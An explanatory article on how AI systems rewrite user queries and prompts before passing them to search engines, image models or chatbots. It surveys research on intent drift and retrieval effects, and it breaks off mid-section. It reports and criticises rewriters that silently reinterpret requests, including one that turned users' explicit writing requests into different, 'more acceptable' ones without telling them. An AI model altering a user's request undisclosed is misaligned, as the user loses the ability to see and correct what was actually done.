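# Keeping to what the user meant when an AI rewrites requests for another model

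## What does it mean for a rewritten request to keep the user's meaning?

When someone types a request into an AI system, a language model often rewrites it before another part of the system carries it out. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce new text in response to input. Here, the rewriter is the language model that rewrites the request, and the downstream model is the system that receives the new version. The downstream model may be another language model, an image generator, or a retrieval system, which is software that searches a collection of documents, videos or web pages and ranks what it finds against a query. Rewriting often improves the result, but it can also change the request into something the user did not want. A downstream model that receives only the new wording will carry it out anyway.

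OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a user who asks, "What are some good restaurants near me?" ChatGPT estimates from the user's IP address that they are in the San Francisco area, and may send an outside search provider the query "top restaurants San Francisco". If ChatGPT has a saved memory that the user is vegan, it may send "good vegan restaurants San Francisco" instead.

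A user types a request, *q*. Their intent, *I*, is what they want done, including conditions they leave unsaid but that are clear from the context, *c* (the location, the memories and the conversation so far). The user more or less knows *I*. The rewriter works from *q* and *c* to produce a rewritten query, *q′*. The search provider gets *q′*, perhaps with a rough location attached, and its results answer *q′*.

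Most kinds of AI product use the same arrangement, for somewhat different reasons. Google says the AI Mode of its search engine breaks a question into subtopics and issues many queries on the user's behalf, since one conversational question can require several searches. ChatGPT's Deep Research feature compiles long reports. According to OpenAI's *deep research* guide for developers, an intermediate model asks the user follow-up questions and then writes a more detailed prompt for the research model. Image generators usually rewrite requests to produce a better picture, though Microsoft's *prompt transformation* page also gives safety as a reason. In teams of AI agents, an orchestrator divides up a task and writes instructions for executors, which each take one part. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK* recommends this to run parts of a job in parallel and to keep the main conversation free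 of the files executors read. But an executor normally starts without the earlier conversation, so the orchestrator has to put any decision the executor needs into the prompt.

### Why faithful does not mean literal

Sending the user's request on unchanged, or pass-through, fails to keep its meaning in the restaurant case, although it seems safe. "Near me" refers to San Francisco only in combination with the location in *c*, so a search provider that receives the sentence without that location is missing part of the meaning, even though no words have changed.

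Keeping the user's meaning can require changing the letters they typed. *WeFair* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a rewriter for short-video search in WeChat, the Chinese messaging app. One user who had been reading articles from *Angewandte Chemie*, a chemistry journal that chemists abbreviate to "Angew", typed "anggwe". The rewriter changed the query to "angew", which brought up research videos. The comparison system returned videos about Engwe, a brand of electric bike.

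Image models could also plausibly produce worse results from a user's literal words than from a good expansion of them. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* warns that turning off the rewriter for its Imagen model may affect both the quality of the images and how closely they match the user's prompt. However, Google is describing its own default setting and gives no figures.

So a rewrite has to be faithful to *I*, but only the user has access to *I*, and the words don't settle it. "Good" could mean well reviewed, cheap, or quiet enough to talk. A rewriter can respect, and an outsider can check, the set of readings that *q* and *c* allow, which is everything a reasonable person with the same words and context could take the user to be asking for. A faithful *q′* stays within that set and leaves open whatever *q* and *c* left open. Context rules out some readings (restaurants in Boston) and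 doesn't affect others (noodle bars, steakhouses).

How much a rewriter may fill in depends on which details the result has to include anyway. Google Cloud's example starts from a prompt for an oil painting, in the style of Van Gogh, of a raccoon in formal clothes and a top hat, and asks for two images. One rewritten prompt put the raccoon in a tuxedo with a white shirt and bow tie. The other specified a suit with a black jacket, and both added brushwork, background colours and dramatic lighting. The original prompt included none of these details. But a painting of formal clothes has to show particular clothes, so a choice was unavoidable, and both choices fit what the user asked for. A restaurant search, by contrast, can return every cuisine, so a rewriter that picked one would be making a choice that could have been left open.

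OpenAI's guide to deep research includes sample instructions for a rewriter that come close to this standard. The rewriter must include every detail the user gave, treat necessary but unstated attributes as open-ended, and invent nothing. But the first rule, to maximize specificity, works against that standard, as does a later one to prefer official or primary websites for product and travel research. Many users would welcome that preference, but a particular user may never have asked for it. The rewriter must also phrase everything in the first person, as if the user were speaking, so the research model gets the user's conditions and the added ones in the same voice.

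Robert Taylor's 1968 paper *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* draws on taped interviews with librarians who served specialists to describe four levels of need. The visceral need may be only a vague dissatisfaction that the person can't put into words. The conscious need is an ill-defined description in the person's head, the formalized need is a rational statement of the question, and the compromised need is the question recast to suit what the person thinks the files can deliver. Librarians usually receive the compromised need. A skilled librarian works back from it with the inquirer to the formalized or even the conscious need, then translates that into a search. One request for a copy of *Aviation Week* turned into work on a broad company proposal about commercial aviation, so handing over the magazine would have met the literal request without helping. In the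 notation above, *q* is a compromised question and *q′* is a second one, which the intermediary composes. One librarian told Taylor, "we redefine the problem to match the search strategy", and Taylor remarked that this, if taken at face value, could redefine librarianship. A software rewriter routinely does much the same thing, but often without a negotiation in which the inquirer can say that isn't what they meant.

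### How a rewrite can miss

Suppose the San Francisco user had asked for "good restaurants near me, open after ten". The rewritten request *q′* can depart in five ways from the readings that this request and its context allow.

| Failure | What the rewriter does | Example of *q′* |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped condition | Leaves out a requirement that the user stated | "good restaurants San Francisco" |
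| Unsupported addition | Adds a detail or condition that neither *q* nor *c* supports | "good restaurants with parking San Francisco open after 10 pm" |
| Narrowing | Puts one particular reading in place of a broad or ambiguous request | "Michelin-starred restaurants San Francisco open after 10 pm" |
| Widening | Stretches the request to cover things that no allowed reading includes | "good restaurants California open after 10 pm" |
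| Replacement of the task | Asks for a different kind of result | "quick late-night dinner recipes" |

These categories overlap. Leaving out the opening hours also widens the request, since it lets in places that close at nine, and adding parking also narrows it. The separate names are still useful because the checks differ. Finding a dropped condition means looking in *q′* for each requirement in *q*. Finding an unsupported addition means looking in *q* or *c* for a source for each detail in *q′*. Narrowing can pass both checks, because *q′* may include every stated requirement and have a source for every word, yet exclude readings that *q* allowed without stating them.

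An example from OpenAI's *Image generation* guide contains two of the five. The user asks for a picture of a "gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf", which leaves it unclear which animal has the scarf. The revised prompt puts it on the otter, which is narrowing. It also describes both animals as "cute and friendly" and specifies a "warm, heartwarming style", though nothing in the request except the hug supports this. Perhaps most people would be happy with the picture, but not someone who wanted the scarf on the cat or an unsentimental nature illustration.

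Narrowing a request does more damage when the rewriter narrows it to the wrong subject. *Not All Queries Need Rewriting* (2026) reports a rewriter that added "in e-commerce platforms" to the question "How does 'taking over payments' work?", although the question was about personal finance. A rewriter can also drop conditions found in the context, not just those in the request. Another WeChat user had searched for the video account of a particular city's education bureau and then typed only "education account". The rewriter added "Education Bureau" but left out the city, and the account the user probably wanted no longer appeared in the first six results.

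The restaurant query itself is slightly too wide. It replaces "near me" with all of San Francisco, where a restaurant can be several miles away. With only an approximate location from an IP address, the rewriter may not be able to do better. A rewriter can therefore depart from the user's meaning because it lacks information, as well as by mistake.

### The crepe cake

Ren and colleagues work through one query in enough detail to distinguish these failures. A WeChat user types "crepe cake". The user has recently searched explicitly for videos of people eating cake, and their older history contains recipe tutorials. The rewriter can output either a new query or a marker that means the system should keep only the original.

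"Crepe cake eating videos" makes the request clear. The added words come from the recent searches and describe what the user is looking for now.

"How to make crepe cake" changes the task from watching someone eat a cake to learning to bake one. A check for whether the context supports each added word would still accept it, because it too has a source, in the old recipe tutorials. A reading should therefore be allowed only if *c* as a whole, with recent evidence counting for more than old, makes it reasonable to think the user is asking for that.

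"Dairy-free crepe cake recipe" adds a restriction, though nothing in the request or the history suggests that the user avoids dairy.

The unchanged query, "crepe cake", adds nothing false, but Ren and colleagues still count it as a failure in this case because the context was good enough to resolve the ambiguity and the rewriter did not use it. If the only standard were to avoid false additions, a rewriter that never changed a word would meet it perfectly without helping anyone. Unchanged queries are also common in practice, making up about 58 percent of those the rewriter processes in WeChat's live system.

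Ren and colleagues reserve "intent drift" for rewrites like "how to make crepe cake", which the context supports but which differ from the user's immediate need. They call the dairy-free version a hallucination, and since their two categories exclude each other, it does not count as drift even though it also leads the user to a recipe. In what follows, intent drift means any gap between what the user wanted and what the rewritten request asks for, so it covers both versions and every dropped condition. *Evaluating LLMs on Conversational Text-to-SQL under Chain Ambiguity and Intent Drift* (2026), which concerns turning conversations into database queries, instead uses the phrase for cases where the user withdraws or replaces an earlier commitment, and *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) uses a similar meaning. In those cases the system has to keep up with a changing goal, whereas a bad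 rewrite departs from a goal that hasn't changed.

The crepe cake verdict also relies partly on hindsight. The user's behaviour after the search confirmed the interest in eating videos, and in the paper's experiments an LLM judge, a language model that scores outputs in place of a human rater, takes such behaviour into account. The rewriter has no access to it. When the context leaves two readings open, a rewriter that picks either one narrows the request on the same evidence, and whether it avoids intent drift is a matter of luck.

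In another of the paper's examples, a user who had recently watched hiring notices from other employers searched for the name of a school, Hangzhou Foreign Languages School. The rewriter added "recruitment". A teacher-recruitment notice and an appointment notice then took second and third place in the results, replacing the encyclopedia video and the video with exam results and enrolment advice that the comparison system had shown. Ren and colleagues mark this as an improvement, and it probably was one. But they inferred what the user wanted from the viewing history, and a parent who was job-hunting could have had a similar history. Their system reduces that risk a little by searching with both the original query and the rewrite, and ranking the videos against both.

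### Why silence is a fault of its own

Silent reinterpretation means acting on a changed or chosen reading of a request without telling the user. For example, if the person looking up the Hangzhou school was a parent, they might not be able to tell from a list of videos that their request had been reinterpreted. Silent reinterpretation differs from intent drift because a system can reinterpret a request correctly without telling the user, or misread it while being open about the reading it chose.

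The vegan user in San Francisco might be choosing a restaurant tonight for their parents, who eat meat. The rewriter adds "vegan" because of the saved memory, which is a reasonable guess but wrong in this case. If the answer begins by saying that it covers vegan restaurants, the user can correct it in a few seconds. Such a statement is a disclosed assumption, an interpretation that the system states so that the user can correct it. Without it, the list looks like a complete answer to the user's question, and it is very hard to notice that the steakhouses are missing.

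Failing to tell the user about a guess causes problems even when the guess is right. The user gets a good list but can't tell that it depended on a guess, so they have no reason to be more careful next time, when the same memory may not apply. The developer also loses feedback, because people don't report errors in an interpretation they didn't know the system had chosen.

A rewriter can therefore make fewer mistakes and still not tell users that it changed their requests, and telling them doesn't fix a bad rewrite. Existing products differ in what they disclose. In Google Cloud's web console, a user who asks for help with an image prompt sees the enhanced version in a box and can edit it before generating anything. In Google Cloud's programming interface, the same feature is on by default for some models, and the interface returns the rewritten prompt only if the original had fewer than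 30 words. OpenAI returns the revised image prompt to the developer's software in a field of the response, so a user who wanted the scarf on the cat can find out why it is on the otter only if the developer displays that field.

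## How often does rewriting a search query change the question?

Search systems altered people's queries long before language models existed. In relevance feedback, a technique from the early 1970s, a user marks some results as relevant, and the system adds words from those documents to the query and searches again. An automatic version, pseudo-relevance feedback, skips the marking and treats the top-ranked documents as relevant. Suppose someone searches for "python feeding schedule", and half of the first ten pages explain how to schedule jobs in the programming language Python. The system adds "function" and "library" to the query, and the second search moves further from snakes, a problem researchers call query drift.

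James Allan, in *Incremental Relevance Feedback for Information Filtering* (1996), used the term differently, for a slow shift in the user's own interests during a search lasting weeks or longer. His method also guarded against drift caused by automatically added words. Each round of feedback started again from the user's original query, and the system multiplied the weight of each added word by 0.3 because the user's own words are generally more reliable. According to *Query-drift prevention for robust query expansion* (2008), automatic expansion improved results on average but still did worse than the original query for many individual requests.

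### What a language model does to a query

A language model can rewrite a query without looking at any documents, so what it adds comes from its training instead of from the first page of results. It can paraphrase the query, add terms, write a hypothetical answer, fill in references to earlier conversation, or split one question into several searches. Many products combine these methods.

Cloudflare's *Query rewriting* page describes a feature that paraphrases queries and adds terms. In its example, a programmer asks, "how do i make this work when my api call keeps failing?" (An API call is a request from one program to another.) The rewriter turns this into "API call failure troubleshooting authentication headers rate limiting network timeout 500 error". The programmer never mentioned authentication or rate limits, which are guesses at the cause. Because the search uses only the rewritten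 query, a page about a rarer cause could rank lower in the results.

Writing a hypothetical answer is a stranger idea. The model first answers the question, and the system then looks for documents that resemble the answer. Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?*, describe two versions, which suit different kinds of retriever. BM25, the standard lexical retriever, scores documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. For BM25, a method called Query2doc joins several copies of the query *q* to the generated passage *d*. Yoon and colleagues used five copies:

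*q⁺* = *q q q q q d*

A dense retriever instead converts each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and ranks documents by how close their vectors are to the query's. For dense retrievers, a method called HyDE averages the vectors of the query and the passage. With one generated passage, where *g* is the function that converts text to a vector, the search vector is

*v* = ½ [*g*(*q*) + *g*(*d*)]

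The passage may contain errors, but the method assumes that even a wrong answer will resemble the right documents. However, this formula gives the model's answer as much weight as the user's question.

A rewriter has to fill in references from the conversation, because a search for "How much does it cost?" won't work unless "it" is specified. *Multi-Perspective Evaluation of Query Reformulation in RAG* (2026) gives the standalone version of one such question as "How much does a copy of the PhD diploma cost?" If the rewriter picks the wrong document from the conversation, the search engine can't detect the mistake.

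Splitting a question into several searches, often called fan-out, gives the rewriter the most freedom. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026), a study of how brands appear in AI search, tracked 80 prompts from real users. ChatGPT ran searches for 20 of them, issuing 42 queries. The study classed 39 of these queries as commercial, meaning that they concerned things like the best options, prices and features. Most of the commercial queries came from prompts that were already commercial, but two of the 20 prompts had asked for information, and both led to a commercial query. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they suggest checking whether a set of searches still fits the user's purpose, as well as whether it covers the topic.

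### Kotte's experiment

*Not All Queries Need Rewriting*, by Varun Kotte of Adobe, reports the experiment in which a rewriter moved a question about "taking over payments" to e-commerce. Kotte instructed a small language model, Ministral 8B, to improve each query for retrieval, "preserving the original intent while improving clarity and adding relevant context". The paper describes this as a common instruction in real products. Its aims can conflict, because a rewriter that has to add context will sometimes add context the user didn't mean. Kotte gave the model only the query, with no conversation or search results, and it changed at least 98 percent of the queries in every dataset.

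The queries came from three datasets in BEIR, a standard collection of search tests with judgments of which documents are relevant to each query. FiQA contains questions about finance, SciFact scientific claims to check against research abstracts, and TREC-COVID queries about pandemic research. Kotte ran the original and rewritten queries through four configurations of dense retrievers, using MPNet and BGE each in its standard form and after extra training on finance questions.

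The score was nDCG@10, which rewards a retriever for putting relevant documents near the top of the first ten results. It starts from a sum over those ten places:

DCG@10 = Σ *relᵢ* / log₂(*i* + 1), for *i* = 1 to 10

Here *relᵢ* is the relevance of the document in place *i*. Dividing by the sum for the best possible ordering gives a score between 0 and 1. If only one document is relevant, the score is 1 when it comes first, 0.63 when it comes second, 0.29 when it comes tenth, and 0 when it comes below tenth.

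| Dataset | Queries | Average change after rewriting | Range over the four configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiQA (finance) | 648 | −9.0% | −10.9% to −6.1% |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 300 | +0.3% | −1.1% to +2.1% |
| TREC-COVID (pandemic research) | 50 | +5.1% | −0.7% to +10.6% |

The finance loss is statistically significant (p < 0.001), and it doesn't depend on one weak rewriter, since rewriting with GPT-4o-mini also lowered the score, by 7.7 percent. The pandemic gain is less certain. It was measured on only 50 queries, and its p-value of 0.024 is above the 0.017 threshold that Kotte set to account for testing three datasets.

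With the standard MPNet retriever, results got worse after rewriting for about 35 percent of the finance questions, improved for 19 percent, and hardly changed for the rest. Even on TREC-COVID, results got worse for 16 of the 50 queries.

### Different words or a different question

A lower score doesn't show that the rewriter changed the question. Kotte read the 20 finance queries with the largest losses and found four patterns, which affected the user's meaning in quite different ways.

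Kotte calls the payments case "context injection", and the added words lowered the score from 0.83 to 0. In a case of "over-specification", the user typed "Tax: 1099 paper form" and the rewriter changed it to "Form 1099-NEC tax filing instructions". The 1099 is a family of US tax forms for reporting many kinds of income, and the NEC version covers payments to non-employees. The rewriter had visibly changed the question by narrowing the form and dropping the word "paper", which mattered because the relevant document was about printing 1099s in general.

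"Over-formalization" keeps the question but loses words that the retriever needs. One user asked, "Does doing your 'research'/'homework' on stocks make any sense?" The rewriter changed this to "Is conducting independent research on stocks beneficial?", and the score fell from 1 to 0 because the relevant document used the phrase "doing your homework". A human librarian would probably have fetched the same page for either version.

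"Terminology drift" is harder to classify. A user asked, "Is it possible to transfer stock into my Roth IRA?" (a type of US retirement account), and the rewriter replaced "transfer" with "rollover". Kotte treats this as a change of vocabulary, since the relevant document says only "transfer". But a rollover usually means moving assets from one retirement account to another, which doesn't help someone whose shares are in an ordinary brokerage account. The rewritten query also begins with "How can I", which implies that the answer to the user's question is yes.

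Kotte doesn't report how often each pattern occurred, so we can't work out from the 9 percent loss how often rewriting changed the question. A rewriter can also change a question without lowering the score if the relevant documents match the new version too. Counting these changes directly requires a judge to compare each rewrite with what the user wanted, as Ren and colleagues arranged for WeChat search.

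Kotte's own explanation for the finance loss is mostly about vocabulary. The paper measures the share of a query's distinct words that appear somewhere in the relevant documents:

VOR = |words in the query ∩ words in the relevant documents| / |words in the query|

Rewriting lowered this share from 0.564 to 0.550 on the finance questions, a statistically significant drop but only about one word in seventy. The rewriter swapped words in about 96 percent of the queries that got worse and 96 percent of those that got better, so swapping words made no difference by itself. On this account, the effect depended on whether the documents used the new words.

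Some individual pandemic queries fit this explanation. Most of the documents use "COVID-19", and changing "2019-nCOV" to "COVID-19" in one query raised its score from 0.32 to 0.87 without changing the question. The evidence that the explanation holds generally is weaker. Kotte also measured how much more common each new word was in the document collection than the word it replaced. The median ratio was 2.54 for pandemic queries that improved, 1.99 for those that got worse, and 2.81 for those that stayed the same, so it doesn't separate the groups well.

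### The same rewrites in other search engines

A larger study, *A Reproducibility Study of LLM-Based Query Reformulation* (Bigdeli, Incesu and colleagues, 2026), makes the difference between words and meaning clearer. It ran ten published rewriting methods on nine datasets under matched conditions and sent the same rewritten queries to three retrievers: BM25, BGE, and SPLADE, which itself uses a neural network to add related terms to queries and documents.

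With GPT-4.1 as the rewriter, BM25 had large gains, and 88 of the 90 combinations of method and dataset scored higher than the original query. On one set of web searches, the best method raised nDCG@10 from 0.506 to 0.695. With SPLADE, 71 of the 90 combinations scored lower than the original. BGE was in between. On eight of the nine datasets, 50 combinations improved, 29 got worse and one tied. On the ninth, DL-HARD, BGE's score for the original queries is so far below its score for every rewrite that a faulty run seems likely.

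On TREC-COVID, all ten methods improved BM25's results and harmed SPLADE's. Both retrievers received the same rewritten text, so the difference must come from how they handle added words, not from how well the text kept the user's meaning. *Large Language Models for Information Retrieval* (2023), a survey, had already described a similar pattern, in which expansion helps weaker retrievers and tends to hurt stronger ones.

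The study also suggests that Kotte's finance result is worse than it had to be. On the same finance dataset with BGE, the ten methods' effects ranged from a 3.4 percent drop in the score to a 5.7 percent gain, while Kotte's rewriter lowered it by 8.7 percent with the standard version of BGE. Much of the gap may be because most of the ten methods add to the user's query, while Kotte's rewriter replaced it. GPT-4.1 is also a far stronger model than Ministral 8B, but the choice of model seems to matter less than the method. When Bigdeli and colleagues compared four models, the method accounted for 55 to 76 percent of the variation in scores, and the model for 8 to 23 percent.

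### Ambiguous and unfamiliar queries

Averages like these can hide the queries on which a rewriter is most likely to go wrong. In *LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries*, Abe, Takeoka and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could answer each query correctly, then measured how much its rewriting helped. With BM25 on a set of web searches, Query2doc raised nDCG@10 by 4.0 points out of 100 when the model (Llama 3 8B) could answer the question, but lowered it by 1.1 points when it couldn't.

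The damage came mainly from questions about who or what something is. A made-up answer to such a question often contains a name, and retrievers give names a lot of weight. "How" questions still benefited, since their answers rarely depend on a name. Of the methods, GaQR worked best on unfamiliar questions. It paraphrases the query without trying to answer it. Newer models can answer many more questions than Llama 3 8B, but a company's private documents or last week's events may be just as unfamiliar to them.

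Abe and colleagues also measured something close to narrowing, using queries that contained a name with at least four possible meanings. They ranked the meanings by Wikipedia page views and scored the search results for each one separately. Rewriting usually helped, or at least did no harm, when the user wanted one of the most popular meanings, but the benefit shrank for rarer ones. Someone looking for the less famous of two people with the same name is therefore likely to benefit less from rewriting than someone who types the same query to find the more famous one.

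Paraphrasing avoided this bias with BM25, where it beat the original query at every level of popularity, but not with E5, a dense retriever. For the most ambiguous names, GaQR cut the share of relevant documents in E5's first hundred results by 38 percentage points, more than either of the other methods. But it also cut that share by 32 points for less ambiguous names, so most of the loss probably has little to do with ambiguity.

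### When the model's answer steers the search

Another problem with hypothetical answers is that the model may be repeating what it learned in training. Yoon and colleagues tested this with fact-checking, where the system has to find evidence for or against a claim. They checked whether each generated passage contained a sentence that followed from the benchmark's evidence. For claims checked against Wikipedia, 83.5 percent of GPT-4o-mini's HyDE passages contained such a sentence.

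Query2doc's first five results contained 40.5 percent of the relevant evidence for claims the model had a matching sentence for, and 23.8 percent for the others. BM25 without rewriting found 31 percent across all claims. Yoon and colleagues conclude that the gains may largely reflect what the model already knew. The lower figure for unmatched claims doesn't prove that rewriting harmed them, because they could be harder to check by any method.

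When a user wants a claim checked, rewriting the query could make the search one-sided. If the model wrongly treats the claim as true, the passage it writes will support the claim, and the retriever will look for similar text. Evidence that this happens is limited. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) reports experiments that planted a hypothesis before an AI agent began to search. The harm was mostly that the agent gave wrong answers when a hedged answer would have been safer. Hypotheses the agent generated itself had smaller and less consistent effects than those supplied by a user. But the two kinds also differed in content and in how often they were correct, so the experiments don't show how much the source of a hypothesis matters.

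### Queries about what to leave out

Passing a query on unchanged can also lose part of its meaning. In *E-SENS*, Kim, Myung and Han (2026) tested 3,452 queries that ask for one thing and exclude another, such as a request for the location of Friday Harbor Airport but nothing about Dayton International Airport. Each query had one correct document and one about the excluded subject. Across four dense retrievers, the excluded document appeared in the first five results for 73 to 89 percent of the queries. The user has to name Dayton to exclude it, but the retriever treats the name as a sign of relevance.

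Deleting an exclusion from a query can improve the search. *Exploring Query Categorisation for Query Expansion* (2015) discusses the query "restaurants not serving Chinese food" and notes that a system could remove the negative term. Under the definitions above, this drops a condition, since Chinese restaurants satisfy the shortened query. When Kim and colleagues replaced queries with versions that left out the exclusion, the retrievers returned far fewer excluded documents but also fewer correct ones. The rewriter had probably removed some useful context along with the unwanted name.

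Their preferred method keeps the original query and has GPT-4o mini write a second one, *q*ₜᵣₐₚ, which contains only the thing to avoid. Each document *d* then gets the score

*S*(*d*) = *s*(*d*, *q*) − *β* *s*(*d*, *q*ₜᵣₐₚ)

where *s* measures similarity and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. With *β* at 0.2, the excluded document appeared about 20 percentage points less often, and the rate of finding the correct document fell by less than half a point. The penalty can misfire when a correct document mentions the excluded subject in passing. Better ranking may also reduce the problem. *Reproducing NevIR* (2025) found that language models which reorder a list of results handled negation 20 percent better than earlier approaches.

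Kim and colleagues' results show that a faithful system has to apply an exclusion when it ranks results, whether or not the words stay in the query. They tested retrievers, so their figures don't show how often rewriters delete exclusions by mistake.

### When to leave a query alone

The simplest way to reduce harm is to give the rewriter less freedom. Kotte tried two other prompts on the finance questions. The minimal one told the model to keep technical terms, names, numbers and acronyms unchanged and to add no new constraints. The aggressive one allowed it to add context and expand abbreviations. Even with the minimal prompt, 23.6 percent of queries scored worse than the original, about a third fewer than the 35.3 percent with the standard prompt. With the aggressive prompt, 42.4 percent scored worse.

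Kotte also tried to predict which rewrites would do harm, using the change in vocabulary overlap with the relevant documents, the share of new words and the change in length. The classifier had an AUC of 0.593 on the finance questions. AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a random harmful rewrite a higher risk score than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. At the threshold Kotte chose, the classifier caught 87 percent of the harmful rewrites, but only 39 percent of the rewrites it flagged were harmful, compared with 35 percent of all rewrites. The test was also optimistic, because measuring vocabulary overlap requires a list of the relevant documents, which isn't available to a working search engine in advance.

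Using the original query whenever the classifier predicted harm gave an average nDCG@10 of 0.563 over the three datasets. Never rewriting gave 0.556, which was not a statistically significant difference. Always rewriting gave 0.554. A perfect predictor, which picked the better version of every query, would have reached 0.604, so selective rewriting could improve results if someone finds a better signal.

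Pass-through is therefore a sensible default for clear, self-contained queries in a field with settled vocabulary. Kotte recommends it there, and would turn rewriting on mainly for collections where the same thing has several names. The case for pass-through is much weaker with BM25, where rewriting consistently improved results, and it doesn't extend to queries that depend on context, such as "how much does it cost?" Kotte's test queries were curated and had no preceding conversation. Kotte expects messier queries to benefit more from rewriting but didn't test any.

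A system that can run a second search can use both the original query and the rewrite. *Query-drift prevention for robust query expansion* merged the results of the original and expanded queries, much as WeChat's system ranks videos against both versions. The merged results were significantly better than those of the original query alone, and more robust than those of the expanded query. Merging won't correct a bad rewrite, but it can keep documents that match the user's own words in the results.

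## What happens when a chatbot's prompts are rewritten before the model answers?

A search engine can merge the results for the original query and the rewrite, but a chatbot usually gives one answer to one prompt. If a rewriter changes the prompt first, the whole answer depends on the change. But the rewriter has more information than a search query provides, because earlier messages in the conversation often show what the user wants.

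### Rewriting prompts that had disappointed people

Sarkar, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational User-AI Intervention*, tested rewriting on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. They looked for messages in which a user seemed dissatisfied, then went back to the prompt behind the disappointing answer. One of these prompts was just "Ruleta Casino".

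A rewriter received that prompt and the conversation before it. It classified the prompt as needing no changes, some changes or a heavy rewrite, and wrote a new version "while keeping the user intent intact". If it added information that wasn't in the conversation, it had to list the assumptions behind the addition and rate how plausible each one was. A chatbot then answered the new prompt, and GPT-4o compared this ending of the conversation with the original one.

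When GPT-4o did both the rewriting and the answering, the judge preferred the new ending in 79.6 percent of cases and the old one in 19.1 percent. It preferred the new ending least often for creative writing, at 73 percent, and most often for technology questions, at 87 percent. The rate was 83 percent in conversations of five or more turns and 78 percent in shorter ones, which makes sense if the rewriter was learning about the user from the context.

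The improvement can't all be attributed to rewriting, though, because the old answers came from whichever model the user had originally talked to, while the new ones came from GPT-4o. The study did not test GPT-4o's answers to the original prompts. Its results for small models suggest that the choice of answering model matters a lot. The new ending won only 36 percent of the time when Llama 3 8B both rewrote the prompts and answered them, but 59 percent when Llama rewrote them and GPT-4o answered.

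GPT-4o was also judging its own answers. As a check, five of the paper's authors rated 100 of the conversations, with at least two raters on each. GPT-4o gave one of the two extreme scores in 82 percent of cases, while the human raters did so in 12 percent and called 23 percent a tie. After Sarkar and colleagues dropped the ties and reduced the remaining scores to a win or a loss, the human raters and GPT-4o agreed moderately well (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

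### How many rewrites kept the intent

The same raters compared the original and rewritten prompts for those 100 conversations. A score of 3 meant exactly the same intent, 2 meant somewhat the same, and 1 meant not at all the same. The average score for each conversation was 2.5 or 3 for 74 percent of the rewrites, 2 for 21 percent, and less than 2 for 5 percent.

Sarkar and colleagues call this "overwhelmingly intent-preserving", which seems generous. About a quarter of the rewrites averaged 2 or below, and even a 2.5 normally means one of two raters thought the intent had shifted. The raters had also designed the study and knew which prompt was the rewrite.

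A more basic problem is that the original users weren't there to say what they had meant. The preference scores have the same problem because GPT-4o had to infer the user's needs from the transcript, so a fuller, better organised answer to a slightly different question could easily win. The study doesn't give separate win rates for rewrites that changed the intent, so we can't tell how often this happened.

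Most of the rewrites with low intent scores were for writing tasks, mainly ones where the user had asked for explicit or inappropriate material. The rewriter made these requests more acceptable and often changed their intent completely. One assumption it listed was that the user wanted a story to be "interesting or humorous, rather than inappropriate". A model may have good reasons to refuse the original request, and the user can at least see a refusal, but here the chatbot carries out a request that the user never made.

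For software questions, the rewrites that lost some of the intent were often meant to make the prompt more specific or to spell out its goal. Those that kept the intent usually just reorganised or shortened the prompt. *PersonaFactory* (2026) describes a system that changes the style of users' messages to produce training data. Its results are consistent with this pattern, since an LLM judge found that 96 percent of the restyled WildChat messages still asked for the same thing. A model's pass rate isn't comparable with human ratings on a three-point scale, but a rewriter told to change only the style plausibly has fewer chances to add something.

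Listing assumptions was a limited safeguard. The raters found assumptions in 74 of the 100 conversations and considered them very plausible in 65 percent of those, but plausibility had no clear relationship with whether the new answer was better. Some losing answers relied on the assumption that the user had Excel 2016 or wanted results in a pandas DataFrame, a table format in Python. Sarkar and colleagues conclude that early in a conversation, when there is little context, the model should ask a question instead of guessing.

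### Requests that arrive in pieces

People often spread a request over several messages, and models handle this badly even when nobody rewrites the messages. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) cut 600 complete instructions into pieces, which a simulated user revealed at most one per message. In one maths problem, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages explain that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he needs 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes.

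Fifteen models scored 39 percent lower on average when instructions were split across several messages than when they got the whole instruction at once. Rewording the instructions to split them up explains little of this drop, since models that received all the pieces as a list in a single message kept 95.1 percent of their performance. Scores fell because the models tended to fill in missing details and propose full answers too early, then rely on those answers later. A model that has already answered "three hours" may not recover when it is told about the melting, which makes the right answer five.

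Those models are now old, and the loss has shrunk on some tasks. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, found that when the user gave some details only in two later messages, GPT-5.5 dropped just from 99 to 96 percent on school maths, but from 65 to 46 percent on a test of searching for hard-to-find information. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) also found losses with every retrieval method it tried for answering questions from documents. It attributes them partly to the conversation and partly to wording, because a retriever finds different documents when a question arrives in fragments.

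### A mediator between the user and the assistant

If models do well when a request is complete but badly when it is spread across several messages, an obvious remedy is to have a rewriter put the pieces together. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call this rewriter a mediator in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. It reads the whole conversation and writes one complete request, and the assistant answers only that request.

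Their argument for the design splits performance into two parts. Let *C* be the conversation, *I* a possible intent and *R* the response. Then

*P*(*R* | *C*) = Σ *P*(*R* | *I*) × *P*(*I* | *C*), summed over all possible intents *I*

The inference part, *P*(*I* | *C*), is the probability that the model infers a particular intent from the conversation. The execution part, *P*(*R* | *I*), is the probability that it gives a particular response once it has inferred that intent. Suppose a model infers the user's intent correctly 60 percent of the time, solves the task in 90 percent of those cases, and never gives the right answer otherwise. It will succeed 54 percent of the time. If a mediator raises the rate of correct inference to 80 percent, success rises to 72 percent with no change to the model.

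The formula assumes that the conversation affects the response only through the intent the model infers from it. Once the model has inferred that intent, the rest of the transcript should make no difference.

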